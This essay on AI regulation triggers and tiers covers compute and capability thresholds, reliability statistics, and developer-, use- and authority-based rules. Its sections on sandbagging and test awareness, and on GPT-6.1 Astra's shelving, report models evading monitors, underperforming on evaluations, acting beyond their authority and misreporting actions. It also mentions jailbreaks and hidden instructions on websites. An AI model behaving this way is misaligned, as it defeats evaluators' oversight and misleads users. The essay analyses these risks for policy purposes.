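The thresholds commit the companies to less than one might expect. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. That argument may be convenient for Anthropic, but it is also a good reason to put thresholds into law, where they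 would bind everyone.

A law could not simply copy the companies' wording. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. According to the forum post, OpenAI had not specified its responses to the Critical level in 2025, so it had to work out many of the duties for that level when it already had a model there.

### What a composite score can tell a regulator

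A regulator might prefer a single number to a set of expert judgements. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides one through item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare people who took different tests. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known results. The models need not all have taken the same benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks overlap enough to link them.

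On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 140 about 27%, and one at 160 about 73%. Ten extra points of capability multiply a model's odds of success on this benchmark by about 2.7, whatever its starting capability.

A higher index score is therefore good evidence that a model will do better on most benchmarks like those in the index, but it doesn't mean that a model at 160 is "7% more capable" than one at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 50 to every *C* and every *D* changes none of the predictions. The size of a point is arbitrary too, so the index's designers have to fix the scale by convention, for example by giving two reference models set scores. New benchmarks can also shift the estimates for old models, so a law that used a score of 160 as a trigger would have to specify the version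 of the index.

The formula also gives each model a single capability level, although real models have uneven strengths. Open-weight models, for instance, seem to lag further behind on cyber skills than overall. A model could have a modest general score and still be dangerously good at biology.

A composite score is more useful for choosing which models to test than for deciding what they should be allowed to do. When Google updates a model, it similarly uses general benchmarks, among other things, to judge whether the new version has changed enough to need another full assessment of its critical capabilities.

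### Tests that are too easy and evaluators who try too little

The same formula shows why a benchmark stops being useful once models do very well on it, which people call *saturation*. On the invented benchmark, models with capabilities of 145 and 155 would score 38% and 62%, a clear difference. Models at 190 and 200 would score 98.2% and 99.3%, a difference that a few badly marked questions could hide. A perfect score, like Astra's on ExploitBench, puts no upper limit on the model's estimated capability.

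Evaluators can write harder tests, but good ones are expensive and tend to be small. If a model solved 16 of 20 tasks, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks would run from about 56% to 94%. Such a test also goes out of date quickly, because people publish the flaws and how to exploit them, and the next model may train on what they wrote. Open-ended searches by experts don't saturate in this way, but a regulator would find them hard to repeat under the same conditions for another company's model.

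Even a hard enough test depends on full elicitation, which in practice means giving a model suitable tools, enough computation and enough attempts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the elements that companies' policies share. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of producing a working attack per attempt. An evaluator who lets it try once will usually see it fail, but an attacker who lets it try 100 times has a 99.4% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The attacker can tell which attempt worked by running each one.

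A failed test can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator gave up too early. Google accepts that outsiders may put far more effort than it does into drawing out a model's capabilities, and says its tests must therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does. That exception seems fair for a model that stays inside Google, but less so for one whose weights other laboratories could download. People can also keep finding better ways to use any model after its release.

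### Models that may perform differently in tests

A capable model may also notice that it is being tested and do worse on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Developers have hoped to catch this by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra shows that this method isn't fully reliable. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating.

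These results mostly come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so without being told to, and OpenAI found that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hid reasoning in innocent-looking text, so the problem may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Still, a regulator now has less reason to trust a low score from such a model, even when its written reasoning looks honest. Other measurements would help. For example, evaluators should look again if a model's pretraining loss is much better than its test results would suggest.

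Awareness of tests can also distort measurements of reliability, but in the opposite direction, by making a system look better than it is. For example, an agent that exceeds its authority in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, would misbehave in only 1% of tests. Running more of the same tests would measure that 1% more precisely without bringing the estimate closer to 5%.

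Google and Anthropic both now account for this kind of problem. Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness covers a model's ability to discover details of its deployment and get around basic oversight. Anthropic warns that once AI systems can automate research, they may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety, so developers should consider whether that evidence has been manipulated.

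### How to measure reliability

Suppose a system completes 300 independent trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^300. At a failure rate of 1% that chance is 4.9%, and at higher rates it is lower still. We can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than about 1% of the time. For *n* clean trials, the upper limit is

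1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 0.1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests with tempting targets that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is clearly an improvement, but how strongly it supports Astra's reliability depends on the number of tests. Zero failures in 20 independent tests would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and zero in 300 with a rate of up to 1%.

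Small failure rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of completing a 50-step task in which every step must be right. To complete 99% of such tasks, it could fail on only about one step in 5,000.

Real agents can do better than this because they notice some of their mistakes. An agent that repaired half its errors would complete about 78% of the same tasks. But some errors, such as deleting a database or paying the wrong account, may be permanent. It is therefore better to test whole tasks than to multiply success rates for single steps, and to count serious failures separately from trivial ones.

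### When the trials are not independent

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the system. Repeating tasks can violate the independence assumption. If 300 trials consist of 30 tasks run ten times each, and the system nearly always does the same thing on the same task, the evaluators learn little more than they would from 30 trials, and the upper limit is closer to 10% than to 1%.

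An agent's failure rate can also change when the requests it receives change. Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of ordinary requests and on 20% of requests that contain hidden malicious instructions. If 1% of the requests in testing are malicious, its overall failure rate is about 0.7%. If criminals later discover the agent and the malicious share rises to 30%, its failure rate becomes about 6.4%, even though the agent is the same.

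Adversaries also choose their attempts instead of drawing them at random, and they learn from each failure. On OpenAI's set of cyber *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If an attacker made ten such attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. A clever attacker could do better, and then share the successful prompt with thousands of others. The 91.5% covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI has further layers that watch for misuse. Since a failure rate for random requests can't serve as a failure rate under attack, it makes more sense to report how much skill, time and money a determined team needed to get through.

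### A proposal to certify failure rates

In April 2026, *Bounding the Black Box* proposed a way to make "acceptable risk" measurable. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system must meet it. The developer then uses statistical tests to calculate an upper bound on the system's real failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if this bound is no higher than δ. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where a function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

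The proposal's worked example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. For each of many test images, the method creates slightly altered copies with glare, scratches or noise, and records how close the network comes to giving its most likely wrong answer. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and transforms them to fit one if they don't. It then uses the curve to calculate how often an altered image would make the network give a wrong answer, averages the results over all the images, and adds a margin of error. The method doesn't require access to the inside of the network.

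With the curve, testers don't have to wait for a rare failure to happen. In earlier work, the method's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations on small aircraft-collision networks of about 300 neurons, and took under 16 minutes where the exact calculation took hours. That is encouraging for failure rates of a few percent, but it is little evidence that the method works for a rate of one in a billion. On a normal curve, one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, and a sample of ordinary size has no data that far out to show whether the curve still fits.

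The margin of error is an even bigger obstacle. The proposal uses Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of images needed is

*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*t*²)

where *t* is the margin and *α* is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, *n* is about 2.3 × 10^18. A laboratory that processed a billion images a second would need 73 years. The proposal admits that the inequality is very conservative, and its braking example describes a procedure without reporting a measured failure rate. So it doesn't show that anyone can certify a neural network to the standards of aviation.

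The proposal is more convincing for modest targets. About 460 independent trials without a failure would be enough to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, without assuming a normal distribution. The proposal's idea that the authority should announce the acceptable rate before anyone sees the results is its best, and it holds up despite the problems with the statistics. It prevents a developer from looking at its test scores first and then deciding that they are good enough.

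The certificate would not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range. It also fits language models poorly. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the results often failed the check for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The method's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth in one comparison. A braking camera has one job and a fairly well-defined set of conditions, but nobody can write down a comparable set for an agent that works on anything its users ask for.

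### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, a model failed on reliability although its capability was not in doubt. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (CNA (2026), *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*), but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

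The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, and OpenAI had released it with safeguards less than four weeks earlier. Rules based only on capability would presumably have put both models in the same tier and given them the same duties. The models differed in whether they stayed within their instructions and told the truth about what they had done, which none of the three main categories in OpenAI's framework measures. OpenAI stopped the newer model's release because the company also runs alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

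OpenAI made this decision about its own product, under a standard that outsiders can't check. It published no maximum acceptable failure rate. Doing worse than the previous model is a practical warning sign, because using it doesn't require agreement on an acceptable rate, but it would make a poor legal standard. A developer whose last model was very unreliable could pass easily, while one whose last model was excellent might have to withhold a good successor.

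### More duties or fewer permissions

A regime can respond to low reliability by giving the responsible people more duties, such as monitoring the system or approving its actions. It can also give the system fewer permissions. The expected damage is roughly

number of actions × failure rate × share of failures not caught in time × harm per failure

Monitoring and approval reduce the share of errors that go uncaught, while restrictions on what a system may do reduce the number of actions it takes and the cost of each error. Suppose an agent pays 10,000 invoices a year and gets 1% of them wrong, at an average cost of $2,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. A human check that catches 80% of the errors prevents $160,000 of that loss, so it is worth having if it costs less than $160,000. These requirements can be expensive, though. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as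 much computation as the model use it monitors.

Extra duties are a better response than fewer permissions when people can see errors in time to undo them. They help much less when an error is permanent or the system hides it. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority and misreported its actions, and these faults make each other worse. A person who approves an agent's work often relies on the agent's own account of it, so an agent with both faults can get past the check. Such a system should have fewer permissions, and its operators should keep logs that don't depend on its honesty. Neither response is worth much trouble for a shop's chatbot that often gets the opening hours wrong, because it can do little harm.

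If nobody has measured a system's reliability, it makes sense to start with few permissions and add more as the evidence comes in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes such a sequence, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protections when the public does. The size of each step should depend on how much damage a failure would do. After 300 realistic trials without a mistake, an agent could reasonably sort a company's support requests by itself, since one mistake in a hundred would do little damage. A person would still need to approve each payment if the agent handled the company's invoices.

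## Sorting by developer, by use and by delegated authority

A model's training compute and test scores are the same whether its developer guards it well or badly, and whether a bank uses it to draft emails or to move money. To account for these differences, a regime can base its duties on who develops the model, what task people use it for, or how much authority they give it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

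In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that frontier AI law cover the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, rather than particular models or uses.

They argue, in part, that triggers based on the model work badly. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, for instance, would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small but capable reasoning model from 2024. A trigger based on dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities if finding one immediately brings strict duties.

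They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithm that makes powerful models possible, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might run hundreds of small models together, each far below any threshold. Or it might create a danger by connecting a very capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons to a much weaker model that has some.

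Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They can approve drugs one at a time, since a drugmaker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Like a bank, an AI developer keeps running its models after release, while attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

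Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending counts only if it goes towards models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at roughly human level or above. The figure is an illustration, and legislators could count spending on computing instead.

Small changes in a threshold's wording can change which companies it covers. Ball's (2025) draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, also uses $1 billion but counts spending over the preceding 36 months. A company that spent $340 million a year would cross that threshold after three years but would never reach the one in the Carnegie paper. Ball adds up the spending of all businesses under common control to stop companies from dividing their spending among subsidiaries.

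His draft gives a newly covered developer 120 days to publish its safety framework, starting when the spending appears in its audited accounts. If a company crossed the threshold in February 2027 and its auditors finished that year's accounts in March 2028, its framework would be due in July 2028, 17 months after it crossed. That is a long delay, since open-weight models can catch up with the frontier in a few months. Counting planned spending, as the Carnegie version does, would avoid most of it.

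Once the law covers a company, the duties it imposes can apply to everything the company does. Under a model-based rule, a developer might have to publish test results for each new model, and someone would have to decide whether an old model with extra training or new tools counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on all the systems it trains, stores or runs. It would disclose major new capabilities, dangerous tendencies and the tests it used to look for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable, whatever the company called it.

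Heavier duties could include a chief risk officer who reports to the board, independent auditors for the riskiest decisions, or even the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't endorse any of these, and say they might disagree with each other about the details.

### A small firm and a retail giant

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against generic developer-level thresholds such as headcount. One reason, which Bommasani also gave in 2023, is that small, young companies can build influential models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had since become another example. The report adds that such thresholds could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on an earlier draft, agreed that compute thresholds combined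 with other measures were preferable for the time being.

The California report disagrees with Ball and Ramakrishnan less than it appears to, because it mainly objects to customary business measures, while their trigger counts only spending on advanced AI.

Suppose a firm of 30 people with a budget of $20 million a year downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on data about viruses, until it can help a novice make a biological weapon. A spending threshold of $1 billion a year would miss this firm. A threshold of $20 million would cover it, but would also cover many start-ups with harmless models, and the next dangerous firm might spend only $5 million.

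Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they do not have a very good answer. If only a few firms were involved, a separate set of company rules might work. Otherwise, governments might consider restricting who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail anyway. They are more confident that society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They described this spread as a possibility in July 2025, but judging by GLM-5.3, much of it has already happened for cyberattack abilities.

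Suppose a retailer with 300,000 employees spends $1.2 billion a year on 400 models that forecast demand and plan delivery routes. A threshold based on staff, revenue or total AI spending would cover the retailer. The Carnegie definition would rightly exempt it, because none of these models is meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. But to apply that definition, an official would have to find out what the models are for, and one reason to regulate companies was to avoid such questions.

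Sorting by developer therefore works best for dangers that appear first at the leading companies. American bills already mix the approaches, often combining a compute threshold with one for computing cost or revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Attaching rules to the task

A use-based rule names a task, such as hiring, diagnosing disease or deciding where to send police, and places duties on the people who use AI for it, regardless of the model's size.

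Such rules handle weak but consequential systems well. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with a formula that has 20 variables and fits in a spreadsheet. The formula took almost no computation to build, has no dangerous abilities, and comes from a company that spends very little on research. But if it ranks 100,000 qualified applicants each year and wrongly rejects 2% of them, 2,000 people a year lose a chance at a job.

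A fixed task also makes the system easier to test. An auditor can sample past applications, ask experienced recruiters which applicants were qualified, and compare how often the system rejects qualified men and qualified women. The rules can also suit the setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that self-driving cars need rules about road safety, while classroom assistants may need stronger protections for children.

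General-purpose models are much harder to fit into a list of tasks. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and users of AI, except small businesses. It would have covered AI decisions that could materially affect people's access to things like jobs, insurance and health care, or the terms on which they got them. But its definition of a "decision" included smaller choices leading up to a final one.

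Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that advertises a job on social media. Because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, the company would plausibly have to write both documents before posting it. It might also have to write them if it used a language model to help draft the job description. They worry that such paperwork would put some companies off AI and lead others to leave every decision about it to senior managers, even though the benefits of a general-purpose technology come largely from many people experimenting with it.

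A narrower definition that covered only final decisions would also cause problems. A recruiter could paste 200 CVs into a chatbot, ask for the best ten, and choose one of them herself. She would have made the final decision, but 190 people would have lost their chance before she read anything about them. A better test might be whether the AI's output removes someone from consideration. That would cover the shortlist and exempt the job description, although a court would still have to decide whether it covered the social media algorithm.

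The developer of a general-purpose model also may not know what people use it for. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, but could not determine whether the financial trades some agents ordered had really taken place. A use-based rule therefore has to bind the customer, but customers usually can't detect or repair a fault that arose in training, such as a tendency to deceive users.

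These are reasons to keep use-based rules narrow, but few people propose abandoning them. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave specialised systems out of their proposal and accept that an impact assessment may be prudent when an insurer uses AI to decide claims. Ball's draft statute preserves the states' power to regulate how AI is used. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, recommends frontier rules in addition to rules on particular uses.

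### How much an agent may do without asking

A rule about hiring applies equally to software that suggests a shortlist and to an agent that interviews the applicants and sends the successful one a contract. To distinguish between them, a regime needs to measure how much authority people have delegated to each.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user.

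| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Controls it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans the work | It acts only when the user asks or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Either side can hand over work, and both can see progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | The user can give detailed feedback |
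| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | The user can set conditions for approval |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything itself | The user has an emergency off switch |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is easy to miss. Before writing up research, an agent at level 3 might ask what the user wants from the report, while an agent at level 4 picks a format and asks only whether the user approves.

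Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions, while a simple program that does calculations all day without supervision is highly autonomous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats their warning that capability benchmarks alone can't show how autonomous an agent is.

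"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the certifier would run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate.

One proposed way to find an agent's level is to first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, a person gives it gradually more help, starting with simple approvals, until it succeeds.

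This test has a weakness as a basis for regulation. If two agents never ask for help, the one that fails more often would score as less autonomous, because it needs more help to reach the required success rate. A regulator would probably worry more about that agent. It would be safer to record how often an agent acts without asking and to measure its success separately.

A certificate also can't guarantee that users will supervise an agent as its designers intended. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users to approve each action by default, but new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners, so many of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. A user who steps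 in when necessary but doesn't approve actions in advance doesn't fit neatly into any of the five levels.

In Anthropic's larger sample, from late 2025 and early 2026, 73% of actions appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is fairly reassuring, although 0.8% of a million is still 8,000 actions. People were also less involved where the work was harder, with 67% of actions on the most complex tasks having human involvement, against 87% on the simplest. (Claude made these classifications itself, and Anthropic could not see any checks that customers carried out later.)

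### Agent profiles

Autonomy is only one of the four properties that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use to describe agents. They grade each from 0 to 5.

*Autonomy* is the ability to act without outside direction. The autonomy scale is adapted from the one for self-driving cars, and runs from a system that does only what a person dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. *Efficacy* is how much the agent can affect the world, which depends on its powers and its surroundings. *Goal complexity* ranges from a single direct aim to goals that the agent must break into many competing parts, or even devise for itself. *Generality* is the range of tasks the agent can do.

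They use four well-known systems to show how the grades combine into a profile:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy, but AlphaGo can only affect a game. Waymo's car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but a narrower range of tasks. Averaging these properties would hide the differences, which matter because each property calls for a different response. Greater autonomy requires closer monitoring, and greater efficacy requires stronger safety measures. Complex goals make it harder to check whether the agent is doing what people want. Generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are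 enough.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's efficacy by the size of its impact and which of three kinds of environment it acts in. A simulated environment is a closed world such as a game. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people, and in a physical one, it acts directly on objects. An agent with limited powers gets a 1 in a simulated environment, a 2 in a mediated one and a 3 in a physical one. An agent with nearly complete control gets a 3, 4 or 5 respectively.

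An agent that can pay bills doesn't fit this scheme well. It has real effects without a person in between, but it doesn't touch physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grades a starting point and suggest that considering the speed, scale and reversibility of an agent's actions might improve them. For an agent that pays bills, all three seem more useful than the type of environment.

### The same model with three kinds of authority

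*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Products with very different powers can therefore run on the same model.

Suppose a manufacturer uses one model to help it buy parts. The manufacturer places 1,000 orders a month, averaging $2,000 each, and 1% of the model's choices are so bad that the money is wasted.

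At first the model is an adviser. It recommends a supplier when a buyer asks, and the buyer checks the recommendation and places the order. This is level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale. If the buyers catch nine of the ten bad choices each month, the company loses $2,000.

The company then turns the model into a supervised agent at level 4, which prepares each order and sends it once a buyer clicks "approve". The buyers no longer do their own research, so they catch only six bad orders and the monthly loss is $8,000. After a few months of nearly always clicking "approve", they catch only two, and the monthly loss rises to $16,000. Feng and colleagues describe this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4.

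Finally, the company lets the agent order and pay by itself from an account that holds $3 million. This is level 5, where the buyers can only read the agent's log and switch it off. All ten bad orders now go through, at a cost of $20,000 a month.

On these figures, removing approval adds only $4,000 to the average monthly loss, and the company might well save more than that in buyers' time. But it raises the worst-case loss far more. Suppose a criminal hides instructions on a supplier's website and the AI system follows them. The adviser can only make a bad recommendation. The supervised agent still needs a buyer to click to approve each payment, and even an inattentive buyer might notice a payment of $500,000 to an unknown company. The unsupervised agent could empty the account before anyone read the log.

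A daily spending limit of $150,000 would rarely interfere with the company's normal orders, which come to about $100,000 per working day. With that limit, and with somebody reading the log every day, the most the company could lose would fall from $3 million to about $150,000. The agent would still be at level 5, because it would ask for approval no more often than before. A trigger based on delegated authority should therefore depend on what an agent can do, including how much it can spend, as well as how often it has to ask.

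### What each trigger catches and misses

All three versions of the buying agent have the same developer and the same task, which is unlikely to appear on any list of high-risk uses. Only a trigger based on authority would distinguish between them. A different trigger works better for other systems.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How officials can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's spending on advanced AI | Weak security, risky internal projects and groups of small models at the largest developers | A 30-person firm with a dangerous model | From budgets, or later from audited accounts |
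| Use | A simple formula that ranks job applicants | Faults from training, and uses that nobody foresaw or declared | From the organisation using the system, usually once it is in use |
| Delegated authority | An agent that can spend $3 million without asking | A chatbot that helps someone plan an attack and leaves the rest to them | From permissions and logs, though a user may be able to change the permissions in seconds |

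Spending is the easiest of these to verify, because companies already keep accounts and auditors check them. Use is harder to verify. *The California Report* warns that a rule may have little effect when companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them, and gives an AI policy in New York as an example. Outsiders know even less about how agents operate. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on safety in 240 entries across their 30 agents, and found none for 135 of the entries. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself.

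Even a regime that used all three triggers and had perfect information about companies would miss some serious dangers. If the 30-person firm publishes its model's weights, a terrorist can download them and run the model on his own computer. The firm spends too little to count as a large developer, the terrorist won't declare what he is using the model for, and the model needs no authority to act if it only gives him advice. Catching this model before its release would require testing what it can do.

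## Combining the measurements into tiers and duties

Training compute, test results, company spending, use and delegated authority each miss some dangerous systems, so most regimes rely on more than one of them. They also need a rule for combining the results, and this rule can matter as much as the measurements. For example, a small company that trains a very large model falls into the strict tier if the law requires either a large model or a large company, but not if it requires both.

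### Rules for combining triggers

The narrowest rule puts a developer or system in the strict tier only if it meets every condition. Under California's SB 53, for example, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer", with much heavier duties, only if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has spent $2 billion on training but has not sold anything is therefore not "large".

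An extra condition can only shrink the strict tier, but how much it shrinks depends on whether the conditions measure different things. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's law originally applied to models that had both used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. The two conditions measure nearly the same thing. On chips that perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million and meets both conditions. If the price fell to $1, the same run would cost $69 million and the law would not apply.

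The broadest kind of rule applies to a system that meets any one of its conditions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, proposes such a rule in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). The rule would prohibit any system that used more than 10^27 FLOP in training or uses more than 10^20 FLOP per second when it runs, until governments agreed to lift the cap. A developer could not avoid the ban by training a smaller model and running it on far more hardware.

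Suppose a regime uses four tests with independent errors, and each detects 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If a system must fail all four to enter the strict tier, the regime detects only 41% of the dangerous systems (0.8^4) but flags almost no harmless ones. If failing any one is enough, it detects 99.8% and flags 18.5% of the harmless ones. In the invented market of 1,000 systems from the first section, where a missed agent cost as much as 125 needless audits, the total cost would be about $148 million under the "all" rule and $39 million under the "any" rule. Real tests tend to miss the same systems, so the gap would be smaller. If audits cost ten times as much, the "all" rule would be cheaper.

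When there are more than two tiers, a regime can score a system separately on each property and use the highest score. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose this for deciding who may obtain an AI system and on what terms. Their formula is

*T* = max{*T*_C, *T*_A, *T*_D, *T*_S}

where the scores, each from 1 to 3, cover capability, autonomy, how serious a failure would be in the system's field, and the system's use and safety record. Anyone may use a Tier 1 system anonymously and download its weights. In Tier 2, developers check users more closely as capability rises. Tier 3 systems are for vetted organisations, and their weights stay private.

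Most of the detailed rules push systems into higher tiers. Training compute can raise a model's capability score but can't lower it. An agent that works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world moves towards Tier 3 even if its model is weak. A developer can't lower a system's tier by declaring that it is for education. The regulator may also place a system one tier higher until its developer provides evidence that it is safe, which gives developers a good reason to produce that evidence.

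Taking the highest score is a problem because the other scores then have no effect. Toh and Jain assign at least Tier 3 to any system offered for operational use in aviation. A simple program that predicts when an aircraft's tyres need replacing would therefore share a tier with the most capable models in the world, and only vetted organisations could have it.

Counting avoids this by making the tier depend on how many dangerous properties a system has. The Future of Life Institute counts autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strongly autonomous if it can do tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the world, without much human oversight. It is strongly general if it has a wide range of uses, including ones it was not trained for, and can learn new tasks. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, which for a general model means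 a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-3 was strong only in generality, so both are in Tier 1. OpenAI's o3 was strong in generality and intelligence, so it is in Tier 2.

Counting the properties treats them as interchangeable, which sometimes gives odd results. The proposal lists MuZero, a program that learns to play board and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in Tier 2 with o3, where national authorities would have to approve a numerical limit on its risk of major harm before anyone could use it, even though a game-playing program seems unlikely to cause major harm.

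The most flexible arrangement is a grid, with levels of capability down one side and kinds of use along the other. Legislators can set the duties for each cell separately. A weak model in a hospital might need clinical testing, a frontier model open to the public might need protection against misuse, and a frontier model in a hospital might need both. All the other rules for combining measurements can be written as grids too. But somebody has to justify every cell, and a grid with three levels of capability and three kinds of use has nine. Adding three levels of delegated authority makes 27, and then adding three levels of reliability makes 81.

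### Five systems under three rules

To see where the rules disagree, we can sort five invented systems.

A phone maker with annual revenue of $50 billion puts a small model on its phones to summarise messages. A hospital uses a classifier that ranks emergency patients by urgency about as well as an experienced nurse does, and a nurse reads the list. A start-up publishes the weights of a general model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and is as good as an expert at hacking but mediocre at most other things. A large laboratory sells access to a closed frontier model, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that can do several days of work by itself. A manufacturer runs a small model as an agent that orders parts and pays for them without asking for approval.

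| System | SB 53: compute and revenue | Toh and Jain: highest score | Future of Life Institute: count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message summariser | No duties | Tier 1 | 0: no duties |
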